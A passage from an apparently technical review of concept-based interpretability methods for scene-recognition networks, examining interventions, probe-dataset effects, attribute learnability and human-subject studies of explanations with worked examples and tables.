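For the scores alone, the intervention therefore reveals nothing that the weights don't already contain. The probabilities are more informative, because the classes compete. If $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$ before the step, the probability of class $k$ rises only if

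$$\exp(\Delta_k) > \sum_j p_j \exp(\Delta_j)$$

Suppose a network has three classes, and adding chairs raises the score for "corridor" by 1 and for "waiting room" by 2, but lowers the score for "beach" by 1. One photograph starts with probabilities of 0.30 for corridor, 0.05 for waiting room and 0.65 for beach. The chairs raise its corridor probability to 0.57. Another starts with 0.90 for corridor and 0.05 for each of the others, and the chairs lower its corridor probability to 0.86, because the waiting room score rises more. Chairs would therefore be unlikely to appear in the corridor diagram, even though they always raise the corridor score. An attribute in the diagram has to raise the score of its class more than it raises the scores of the usual competitors, whereas IBD's coefficients don't have to meet this condition.

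This is evidence that the network uses the direction, which the lists from IBD or ELUDE can't establish. It doesn't follow that the network uses the attribute the direction is named after. Doumanoglou and colleagues give three reasons why a seemingly irrelevant attribute might have a positive influence. The network may really be sensitive to it, which would not be surprising in a classifier that is right 56.51% of the time. The effect may be tiny, since RCAV doesn't take size into account. Or the name may be wrong, because the detector doesn't find that attribute reliably. The diagrams don't show which reason applies, so when an unexpected attribute appears in one, it is worth looking at the patches that activate its detector.

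### When a used attribute isn't needed

Adding an attribute everywhere can't show that a prediction needs it. The driveway photograph described earlier is a better test, because Doumanoglou and colleagues removed attributes from its features before adding others. The removal was so thorough that only about one in 20,000 patches in Broden has a lower "road" reading than the edited patches.

| Edit to the features | Prediction | Confidence |
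|---|---|---|
| None | driveway | 69% |
| Remove road | driveway | 30.5% |
| Then add building in its place | apartment building | 22% |
| Remove building instead | driveway | 70.4% |
| Then add airplane in its place | runway | 57% |

Removing the road direction more than halved the network's confidence in "driveway", so the network used that direction. But "driveway" remained the most likely class, so the prediction didn't need it. The building mattered even less, since removing it raised the confidence slightly. The prediction changed only when something new replaced what was removed. Other directions may also carry information about roads, so removing one could leave enough of that information to keep the prediction. Editing the road out of the photograph itself might have changed the prediction.

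Several of the earlier experiments link bedrooms to the bed attribute, but they support different claims. Bed comes first in ELUDE's list for homes and hotels, which is a correlation and shows that beds are typical of the scenes the network classifies that way. An AlexNet recognized fewer bedrooms without its bed unit, so it used the unit, but it probably didn't need it for most bedrooms. The ski resort experiments did remove units that the network needed, but those units weren't chosen by label.

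The 2014 experiment comes closest to showing that a scene classifier needs an attribute. When the team removed parts of bedroom photographs, the bed nearly always remained, but the walls and windows were usually gone by then. A classifier can need the bed in a nearly empty picture but not in a complete one, where the rest of the room also counts towards "bedroom".

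## Changing the probe dataset and checking whether attributes can be learned

An explanation that uses labelled attributes also depends on the photographs in which people labelled them. In *Overlooked Factors* (2022, revised 2023), Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same Places365 ResNet18 once with ADE20K as the probe dataset and once with Pascal. They also tested whether a simple classifier can learn to detect the attributes that explanations use.

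### The same scenes with different photographs

For their simplest comparison, they fitted a linear surrogate that predicts the network's answer from people's attribute labels, much like ELUDE's first fit. They trained it on 60% of each dataset, about 11,800 photographs from ADE20K and 6,100 from Pascal. The table shows the attributes with the largest coefficients for five of the ten scenes they picked at random.

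| Scene | With both | Only with ADE20K | Only with Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | none | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed | cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Corn field | sky | field, plant, streetlight | tyre, dog, water, signboard |
| Car showroom | car | light, trade name, floor, wall | stage, grandstand, baby buggy, ground |
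| Legislative chamber | none | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

The two lists share no attributes for the hockey arena or the legislative chamber. For each of the other eight scenes they share exactly one, usually the obvious one, such as the bed in a bedroom or the trees on a tree farm. The rest of each list seems to depend mostly on the photographs. For instance, "grandstand" helps to explain hockey arenas when the photographs come from ADE20K, and car showrooms when they come from Pascal.

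Both lists can still be accurate summaries of the photographs they came from, but it would be a mistake to read either as a description of what the network uses to recognise a scene. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, so a lamp or a tapestry is often out of frame. If several of the Pascal photographs that the network classifies as corn fields include a dog, "dog" will help a surrogate predict that classification.

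Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimated how well each dataset could support any explanation of this kind. They trained a new last layer on the probe photographs to reproduce the network's original predictions, and it matched 75.7% of them with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. They treat these figures as strict upper bounds. But the original last layer would score 100% using the same feature vector, so the features contain everything needed. The new layer falls short because a few thousand photographs, spread over 365 classes, don't determine the network's class boundaries. A surrogate fitted to the same photographs has the same difficulty. Pascal also has only about half as many photographs as ADE20K, which may account for some of the gap.

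### Units that change their names

Network dissection found a label for 123 of the network's units on both ADE20K and Pascal. Of these, 60 got very different labels on the two datasets according to the paper's main text, or 69 according to its appendix. The paper has no exact rule for what counts as very different, but many cases are clear. Unit 9 is a "plant" unit on one dataset and a "potted plant" unit on the other, which is no real change. Unit 239 changes from "pool table" on ADE20K (IoU 0.069) to "horse" on Pascal (IoU 0.171).

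In the full list, seven of the 123 units have the label "pool table" on ADE20K. On Pascal they get seven different labels: aeroplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and TV monitor. Pascal probably has too few pool tables for that label to be the best match, so each unit gets the next best-fitting attribute.

A unit could respond to both pool tables and horses. To check for this, the team counted the units that scored above 0.04 for both labels, and found only seven among the 69. But the check misses many such units when one of the objects is rare. Every label passes the cut-off on its own dataset, so the check must score both labels on the same one. Suppose horses cover 0.01% of the pixels in ADE20K. A unit's mask covers 0.5%, so even one containing every horse would have an IoU of only 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, which is below the cut-off. More than seven units may therefore respond to both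 objects, or to something the objects share, such as a bulky shape on legs.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how much a label can depend on the luck of which photographs are in the probe dataset. They treat a unit as simply on or off for each photograph. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the measured IoU of every candidate attribute is within $r$ of its true value, where

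$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of candidate attributes and $n$ is the number of photographs in which the unit is on or the attribute is present. With Broden's 1,197 attributes, 1,000 such photographs and $\delta$ = 5%, $r$ is 0.073, which is larger than the winning score of unit 239 on ADE20K. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual error should usually be smaller. Still, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would take about 54,000 such photographs for each attribute, and Broden has 63,305 photographs in total.

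Yan and colleagues also propose reporting a set of labels for each unit. They draw 100 random samples from the probe dataset, with replacement, and label the unit on each. They then add labels to the set, most frequent first, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. On a ResNet50 trained to recognize objects, network dissection's labels were more stable than CLIP-Dissect's. This method measures the effect of sampling within one dataset but not of switching datasets, so a unit labelled "pool table" in all 100 samples of ADE20K could still be labelled "horse" on Pascal.

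### Two accurate detectors at right angles

For the third comparison, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained two TCAV directions for each of 32 fairly common attributes, one on ADE20K and one on Pascal. They then measured the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They also measured each detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a random photograph with the attribute higher than a random one without it.

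| Attribute | Cosine | AUC, ADE20K | AUC, Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.267 | 96.6% | 93.0% |
| Box | 0.086 | 83.0% | 80.1% |
| Pole | 0.059 | 89.0% | 79.3% |
| Bag | 0.006 | 79.4% | 75.4% |
| Rock | −0.024 | 92.6% | 82.8% |
| Mean of all 32 | 0.087 | 92.0% | 88.1% |

The paper's text gives the mean cosine as 0.078 instead. The five cosines in the table average 0.079, so 0.078 may be the mean of these five examples, given by mistake. Either way, the typical angle is about 85°. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the two "rock" directions are no more alike than random ones, although each detects rocks well.

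The made-up layer with a bed in bright light, from the discussion of IBD, shows how this can happen. Suppose that in the first dataset its features are $(\alpha + \beta,\ \beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the amount of bed and $\beta$ the amount of light. The best bed detector then has the direction (1, −1). In the second dataset, suppose the main variation $\beta$ is in colour instead, which raises the first unit and lowers the second, so the features are $(\alpha + \beta,\ 3 - \beta)$. The best detector then adds the two units, which gives $\alpha + 3$.

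Each detector is perfect on its own photographs, but their directions, (1, −1) and (1, 1), are at right angles. The same network represents beds in the same way in both cases. A cosine near zero between the detectors' directions therefore doesn't show that the network lacks a consistent representation of beds, or that either detector responds to something other than beds.

It does show that these directions are unreliable for explaining the network. Suppose a class has the weight vector (0, 1), so beds don't affect its score. Moving along (1, −1) lowers the score in every photograph, and moving along (1, 1) raises it. The TCAV score for "bed" would therefore be 0 with one probe dataset and 1 with the other, and both would wrongly imply that beds affect the class score.

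*Navigating Neural Space* recommends instead computing the direction by subtracting the average features of photographs without the attribute from the average of those with it. If the light and the colour vary independently of beds, they cancel out in the made-up layer, and both datasets give (1, 0). The paper tested the method on three sets of images in which the researchers controlled the attribute and so could measure its true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than a trained classifier's direction was, although the classifier separated the images better. Applying this method to ADE20K and Pascal would help show how much of the disagreement comes from variation unrelated to the attributes.

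Some of the disagreement may also come from chance. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* finds that the variance of a direction falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images used to train it, and *α-TCAV* gives the same rate for the usual ways of computing directions. An attribute that appears in 1% of Pascal has only about 60 positive training photographs, and the detector has 512 weights to fit. Training two directions for the same attribute on separate halves of ADE20K would be a useful control. If their cosine were also near 0.1, swapping the datasets would have added little disagreement. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report this control or test how well the directions from one dataset detect the attribute in the other.

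### Detectors that learn the surroundings

More worryingly, the detectors may respond to whatever tends to appear alongside the attribute, which differs between datasets. *Probing the Probes* (November 2025) tests this on 148 Broden objects. The network is a ResNet50 trained to recognize objects, so the results apply only indirectly to scene classifiers.

The researchers first trained an ordinary detector for each of 148 objects, using 50 photographs that showed the object and 50 that did not. They then collected 50 photographs without the object in which the detector wrongly found it, such as photographs mistaken for ones with horses, and trained a second detector to separate these from ordinary photographs without the object. Although the second detectors were trained without photographs of their objects, they recognized them with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary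 detectors and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two detectors for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms.

They also tested the detectors on photographs in which they had replaced everything behind the object with a random background.

| Type of detector | Original photographs | Random backgrounds |
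|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Ordinary classifier, averaged features | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Trained on outlines, averaged features | 72.8% | 60.7% |

Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, and some objects cover as little as 1% of the picture, so the editing itself may have caused part of the drop in accuracy. But the detectors trained on outlines lost much less accuracy on the same edited pictures, which suggests that the others had relied heavily on the background. Taking the difference of averages gave the lowest accuracy of the four methods on random backgrounds. It removes the influence of light that varies independently of horses, but not the influence of pasture, which appears wherever horses do.

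This could explain the result of the dataset swap. If a "bed" detector trained on ADE20K relies partly on lamps and curtains, and one trained on Pascal relies partly on sleeping cats, both can be accurate and still point in different directions. The same evidence favours training on outlined locations, as IBD does, over training on whole photographs, though even the best detector in the table is far from reliable when the background changes.

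### How learnability is measured

Ramaswamy and colleagues next asked whether the attributes in an explanation are easier to detect than the scene they explain. They fed photographs to a ResNet18 trained on objects and fitted a linear classifier for each attribute to the resulting feature vectors. The main text calls these Broden attributes, but according to the appendix, the photographs came from ADE20K and each attribute had more than ten positive examples. For the scene classes, they used the Places365 network's own accuracy.

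The measure is normalized average precision. Average precision ranks all photographs by the detector's score, computes the precision (the share of correct answers so far) at each photograph that really shows the attribute, and averages the results. It depends on how common the attribute is, because a detector for something rare has more chances to be wrong. Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, therefore replaced the actual number of positive examples with a constant $N$:

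$$P_N = \frac{R\,N}{R\,N + F}$$

$R$ is the share of positive examples found so far, and $F$ is the number of false alarms. Ramaswamy and colleagues set $N$ so that one photograph in 365 would be positive, as for a typical scene class.

Suppose there are 3,650 photographs, so $N$ is 10, and 400 show beds. At some point in the ranking, the detector has found 200 of the beds and raised 20 false alarms. Its ordinary precision is 200/220, or 91%. Its normalized precision is 5/(5 + 20), or 20%, which is roughly what its ordinary precision would be if beds were as rare as a single scene class.

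The median was 7.6% for the attributes and 37.5% for the scene classes. For birds, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

A score of 7.6% is well above the roughly 0.3% that guessing would score. At this base rate, a detector that finds half of the positive photographs and raises a false alarm on 1.7% of the others has a precision of 7.6%. To reach 37.5%, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. So the typical attribute can be detected, though it is much harder to detect than the typical scene.

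For each of ten random scenes, the team then took the five attributes with the largest coefficients in IBD. Of these 50 attributes, 36 were harder to learn than the scene they helped to explain, and every scene had at least two of these harder attributes.

| Scene and its score | Attributes and their scores |
|---|---|
| Bathroom, 43.3% | toilet 39.9%, shower 18.8%, countertop 12.6%, bathtub 11.1%, screen door 9.6% |
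| Kitchen, 33.9% | work surface 24.8%, stove 18.2%, cabinet 10.3%, refrigerator 8.8%, doorframe 2.8% |
| Art gallery, 27.4% | binder 42.6%, drawing 10.8%, painting 10.5%, frame 2.5%, sculpture 0.7% |
| Water park, 38.3% | roller coaster 73.0%, hot tub 59.1%, playground 44.9%, ride 38.0%, swimming pool 36.7% |

All five attributes for "bathroom" are harder to learn than "bathroom", and the same is true of "kitchen".

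### Does a network need to detect toilets to recognize bathrooms?

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue from these results that many explanations may be incorrect. If a network recognizes bathrooms by their toilets and showers, it must first detect them, so it should be at least as good at detecting them as at recognizing bathrooms. Since it isn't, it probably recognizes bathrooms some other way. They conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its attributes are easy to learn, though this alone doesn't make it correct.

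The weak point is the assumption that a network can't recognize the scene better than it detects the attributes. Several weak cues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose one photograph in 365 shows a bathroom, and three cues are each 20 times as common in bathrooms as elsewhere. A photograph with one cue has odds of 20 to 364, or a 5% chance, of showing a bathroom. If the cues are independent, a photograph with all three has odds of 8,000 to 364, or a 96% chance. Real cues overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but a network could still recognize bathrooms well from unreliable signs of toilets, showers and baths.

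The network also doesn't need to identify objects exactly. Mistaking a bidet or a washbasin for a toilet lowers a toilet detector's score, but it is harmless for a scene classifier because all three suggest a bathroom.

The comparison between attributes and scenes was also unequal. The Places365 network learned each scene from thousands of photographs and adjusted all its layers, while the attribute detectors adjusted only a linear layer on top of fixed features, in some cases with little more than ten positive examples. A network trained on 5,000 photographs of bathtubs might detect bathtubs as well as the Places365 network recognizes bathrooms.

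An object's small size is a less convincing excuse for a low score. If a cup raises a unit by 5 at one of the 49 locations, the average over the photograph rises by only about 0.1, so the 1.3% score for "cup" isn't surprising. But the class score depends on the same kind of average, so an object that barely changes the average can't contribute much to the class score through the last layer either. In this case, the attribute's low score does count against the explanation.

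The attribute detectors used features from a different network, which is another possible objection. Ramaswamy and colleagues report in a footnote that features from a Places365 network made no significant difference, but they give no figures.

Some attributes may be hard to learn only because their labels are wrong. *Hide and Seek* discovered the wrong labels in its copy of Broden only after suspecting that SigLIP, a model trained on images and text, couldn't represent some of the attributes.

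The argument therefore doesn't show that the network ignores toilets, but it is a better argument against trusting the names in an explanation. If a classifier can barely tell photographs with sculptures from those without, we have little reason to believe that a direction named "sculpture" represents sculptures.

Keeping only the attributes that are easier to learn than the scene, as Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest, could make some explanations worse. For the art gallery, this would leave only "binder" and remove drawings, paintings, frames and sculptures. The high score for "binder" may also be due to luck. An attribute with little more than ten photographs would have only two or three in a test set of the usual size, and ranking those few highly is enough for a good score.

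### Why IBD's detectors seem so much better

Zhou and colleagues report a mean average precision of 78.4% for the attribute detectors that IBD uses on a ResNet18, which seems to contradict a median of 7.6%. Most of the difference could come from how common positive examples are. A detector that finds 80% of the positives and raises a false alarm on 1% of the negatives has a precision of 80% when there are 20 negatives for every positive, but 18% when there are 364. Zhou and colleagues trained at a ratio of 20 to 1. They don't give the ratio for their validation images or describe any normalization to one positive in 365.

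IBD's detectors also do a different task. They use outlines to detect whether an attribute is present at one location, whereas the learnability test checks whether it is anywhere in the photograph. IBD used features from a network trained on places and reported a mean over 660 objects and parts, which can be well above the median when some attributes are very easy.

The learnability scores therefore don't directly measure the detectors behind IBD's explanations. With outlines, "sculpture" might score much higher than 0.7%. A fair test would compute normalized average precision for each of IBD's own detectors and compare it with the scores of the scenes that detector explains.

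### Better probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but they acknowledge that there are few to choose from. Generated images might help, since researchers could generate beds in many kinds of room to break the link between beds and lamps. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) provides a way to test such images. It includes 41 attributes that also have real photographs, each paired with a class it should help explain, such as "dotted" with Dalmatians. The classes come from ImageNet, an object dataset, so a version for scenes would need new pairs.

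Another option is to label the training photographs themselves. The segmentation model that La Rosa and Gilpin used in place of hand-drawn outlines could mark beds and lamps in Places365. This would remove the mismatch between the two sets of photographs but introduce the model's labelling errors.

Even a dataset that matched the training data perfectly would cover only the attributes someone thought to label. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that labelled detectors in general can find only what researchers are already looking for, and that each attribute must be defined precisely enough to be labelled consistently.

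## Experiments with people who read the explanations

Researchers have also tested attribute explanations on people. In some experiments, people choose which of two explanations seems more reasonable. In others, they decide which of two networks deserves more trust, or predict how a network will classify a photograph. An explanation that does well in one of these tests may not do well in the others. For example, people might find an explanation reasonable but still be unable to use it to predict the network's next answer.

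### Which explanation seems more reasonable

In 2018, Zhou and colleagues tested IBD with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a photograph, a predicted scene and two explanations of that prediction, one from "Robot A" and one from "Robot B". The worker rated on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable, and commented on the difference. Each explanation had up to four heatmaps, which highlighted the top 20% of pixels and could be labelled with an attribute's name.

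In the first experiment, both robots were the same network making the same decision. Workers compared IBD's explanations with labelled units from network dissection and with the single, unlabelled heatmaps of CAM (the class activation map) and Grad-CAM. For each network and pair of methods, at least 40 workers made a total of 200 comparisons. On average, they found IBD's explanations more reasonable than those of each alternative.

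IBD may have had an advantage over the single heatmaps just because it shows more. One worker preferred it because it "provides more pictures and details", though another found the single heatmap simpler and slightly more accurate. Zhou and colleagues had assumed that people favour simple explanations, so the overall preference for longer ones surprised them. The comparison with network dissection is fairer, since both methods show several named heatmaps.

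The paper concludes that IBD's explanations are more faithful, but the workers had no way to check what the network used. One worker preferred IBD's explanation of a locker room because it covered "more items that are usually in a locker room", which is a judgement about locker rooms rather than about the network. Someone who had never run the network could have written a list of typical locker-room objects that might have won the comparison. If a network did use aeroplanes to recognize crosswalks, a faithful explanation would mention them and would probably lose. Adding a few invented explanations to the comparisons would have shown how much the ratings depend on plausibility alone.

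### Which network deserves trust

In their second experiment, Zhou and colleagues used the same explanation method for both robots but varied the network. One robot was always a ResNet50, and the other was an AlexNet, a VGG16, a ResNet18 or a mirrored copy of the ResNet50. Both robots had made the same prediction for the photograph. With IBD's explanations, workers tended to rate the ResNet50 above the three weaker networks and mostly rated it equal to its mirrored copy, as they should. IBD helped workers compare the networks better than CAM did, but only about as well as Grad-CAM or slightly better.

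This is stronger evidence than the first experiment provides, because the question has a right answer, determined by the networks' accuracy. But workers could have found that answer without learning how the networks decide. IBD's attribute detectors were also most accurate on the ResNet50, so that network's heatmaps would have had more fitting labels even if all four networks had used the same evidence. One worker commented on the labels, preferring the ResNet50 because it "correctly saw 'work surface'" and came closer on doors.

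Two later studies with photographs of railway scenes suggest that people often don't notice when a network uses the wrong evidence. In both, an AI classified people near the tracks as in danger or not. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide what each explanation revealed. Each explanation was a set of five pictures that the AI supposedly treated as similar to the one it had classified.

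Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 people to rate how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100. When they agreed with a verdict of "dangerous", the average rating was 90.8 if the pictures matched the scene closely and 44.3 if the pictures shared only a feature such as the colour of a person's clothes. When they disagreed with the verdict, the average was only 40.7 even with closely matching pictures. Participants were free to take the verdict into account, so this isn't an error, but such ratings can reflect the decision more than the explanation. Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by giving both robots the same prediction.

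In the follow-up *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) varied whether all five pictures shared the original's background. A shared background suggested that the AI was using it, although it was irrelevant to the danger. The 59 participants were told in the instructions that too much similarity casts doubt on an AI's ability to handle new images, but their average ratings of 55.0 for the same background and 53.6 for varied backgrounds did not differ significantly. Only five people rated varied backgrounds at least five points higher, while 14 rated the same background higher by that margin. When the pictures showed the person at the wrong distance from the tracks, repeating the background raised the ratings.

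Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have judged which features matter for danger instead of which features the AI used. The result may not apply to IBD, where a reader would see an irrelevant attribute named. In earlier studies they cite, people did detect such biases when each explanation isolated a single feature, such as a watermark on a medical image.

### Rating the labels of units

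La Rosa and Gilpin's user study is the most recent one here to use a Places365 network. They recruited 100 people with experience in AI evaluation tasks and excluded three who finished implausibly fast. Each participant saw a unit's label and image regions that strongly activated the unit, and rated how many of the label's attributes met a criterion, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The criteria were alignment, meaning that the attributes appeared in the regions; precision, meaning that they were neither too general nor too specific; and relevance, meaning that they helped tell scenes apart.

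| Source of the labels | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-drawn outlines | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Segmentation model with the user's own words | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |

The fixed vocabulary scored significantly lower on precision than the other two sources, which did not differ significantly from each other. However, each average in the table covers only six or seven units, because the study's 60 questions about the scene network, each on a different unit, were split among three sources and three criteria. Some of the differences may therefore come from the units rather than the source of their labels.

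Relevance also depends on the participants' own idea of what distinguishes scenes, which may not match the network's.

La Rosa and Gilpin acknowledge weaknesses in their design. They considered having people rank several labels for the same unit, but in the bird experiment one method had to take its labels from a different set of photographs and would have looked wrong every time, so they showed each label on its own. Counting attributes made the task easier for non-experts but favoured one-word labels, because a single attribute can only score none or all, and participants tended to choose "all". On the bird network, the label "bird" got a precision of 3.22, almost the same as the 3.27 for much more specific labels, even when the visible regions showed only heads or wings.

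They conclude that numerical measures such as intersection over union should remain the main way to evaluate unit labels. That seems reasonable for alignment, which a computer can measure on thousands of images. For relevance, a better substitute would be to switch off the unit and see which classes the classifier gets wrong more often.

Directions found without labels need a more basic test of whether people can recognize a common theme in them. *ConEx* (2026) describes such a test with 58 participants. They saw an image with one region highlighted and picked the matching explanation from five candidates for the same class, then described each recognizable candidate in one or two words. If different people choose similar words, the direction has a clear theme. The same test would suit ELUDE's unlabelled features, whose themes the researchers judged by eye.

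### What the network will predict

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested in *Overlooked Factors* whether explanations help people predict a scene classifier's answer. They recruited 125 participants from Mechanical Turk, who had little background in machine learning (an average self-rating of 2.5 out of 5). Participants looked at each photograph and ticked the attributes they saw in it from a list. The page then added up the weights of the ticked attributes for each of four scenes, and participants chose the scene they thought the classifier had predicted. The scenes had names like "Scene A" so that participants couldn't simply rely on what they already knew about a scene such as a kitchen.

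The explanations came from a linear surrogate fitted to attribute labels, and used 8, 16 or 32 attributes. A comparison group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of attributes. Each group had 25 people except the 32-attribute group, which had 50 people who saw five photographs each because ten took too long.

| Explanation | Attributes recognized | Correct predictions | Median time per photograph |
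|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attributes | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 attributes | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 attributes | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example photographs | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

The second column is recall, the share of the attributes present in a photograph that participants ticked. Participants spent more time on longer lists but less per attribute (2.2 seconds with 8 attributes and 1.4 seconds with 32), so they may have become less careful. The longer lists also included things like buckets, pots and bins, which are easy to overlook in a list of any length. Comparing the groups on only the attributes that all the lists shared would separate these two causes.

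All four groups did far better than the 25% expected from guessing. The attributes' advantage over example photographs was at most 4.8 percentage points. If the reported standard deviations describe differences between participants, that gap has a standard error of about 8 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

The comparison is also uneven. For the groups with attributes, Ramaswamy and colleagues worked out each prediction from the boxes the person had ticked, taking the scene with the highest total score, so the "correct predictions" are not the participants' own guesses. They also used only photographs for which the correct attribute labels lead to the network's answer, so anyone whose ticks matched the labels would have scored 100%. The 64.8% therefore measures how often ticking errors left the answer unchanged, and shows little about whether people understood the network. Both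 choices should favour the attributes, since the photographs were selected to suit them and participants did not have to add up the scores. Even so, the attributes hardly beat example photographs, which took less time.

A more demanding test is to show people explanations during training and then remove them. In *VisionLogic* (2025), participants train on images with explanations and the model's predictions, then must predict the model's answers from new images alone. A control group never sees an explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 1,150 people. One part used photographs of huskies and wolves and a deliberately biased classifier, so that knowing what wolves look like would not help. Participants trained on five examples and predicted the classifier's answers for seven new ones. Uninformative explanations made their predictions worse than having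 no explanation. A plausible but wrong list of attributes for a scene could have the same effect, which is a good reason to include a group without explanations when testing such lists.

### Short explanations and fidelity

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked participants how long an explanation should be. They showed examples with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 attributes, along with the share of the network's predictions that each length explained correctly. Of the participants, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 attributes (28%, 33% and 21% respectively), and only 6% chose 64.

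The paper derives an upper limit of 32 attributes from this and the drop in recall. But participants never tried the prediction task with 64 attributes, and their predictions were about as accurate with 32 as with 8. The limit is therefore based mainly on the preferences of people who had no need to use the explanation. The paper notes that developers looking for a fault in a network might accept a longer list for higher fidelity.

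Shortening a list of attributes can lose a lot of information even when each omitted attribute seems minor. In the paper's example, the explanation of "bedroom" uses 37 attributes, from bed (+4.2) and coffee table (−1.5) down to flower (−0.1). In absolute value, the eight largest weights add up to 11.9 and the other 29 to 11.3. Leaving out those 29 would remove almost half of the total weight, although refitting the remaining eight could recover some of what was lost.

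A longer list might therefore help people predict the network better, even though they recognize a smaller share of the attributes on it. Suppose that 8 attributes reproduce the network's answer on 50% of all photographs and 32 reproduce it on 70%. If people's ticks lead to the right scene in about 64% of those cases, as in the study, they would get 32% of all photographs right with the short list and 45% with the long one. This ignores the other photographs, where wrong ticks could still lead to the right scene by chance. The long list would take people 46 seconds per photograph instead of 17.

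An explanation can also be hard to understand because of how it expresses each attribute. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained a Places365 ResNet18 using a fixed number of attributes, 16 for indoors and outdoors and 32 for finer categories. They expressed each attribute as a person's yes-or-no label, a detector's probability or a detector's unrestricted number, and measured the average distance between the explanation's outputs and the network's.

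When Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted the explanation to all the network's outputs, unrestricted numbers came closest. For indoors and outdoors, the distance was 0.93, compared with 4.20 for yes-or-no labels. For the 20 most common scenes, it was 2.20, compared with 4.12. They describe this as a trade-off between understandability and faithfulness, though they measure something closer to fidelity. The trade-off isn't perfectly regular, since probabilities did worse than yes-or-no labels for indoors and outdoors, with a distance of 6.79. Some of the improvement may also come from leakage, as they acknowledge.

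When the explanation used yes-or-no labels, the three most important attributes for "bedroom" were bed, building (which counts against "bedroom") and pillow. When it used unrestricted numbers, they were wardrobe, pitcher and flag. The second explanation tracks the network's outputs more closely, but workers like those in the 2018 study would probably call the first list more reasonable. Among six versions of the explanation, any two typically shared only one of their ten most important attributes for a scene.

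IBD can keep its lists short because the residual covers the rest. But people can't tell how large the residual will be for a new photograph by looking at it, even though they can see whether the photograph shows a sofa.
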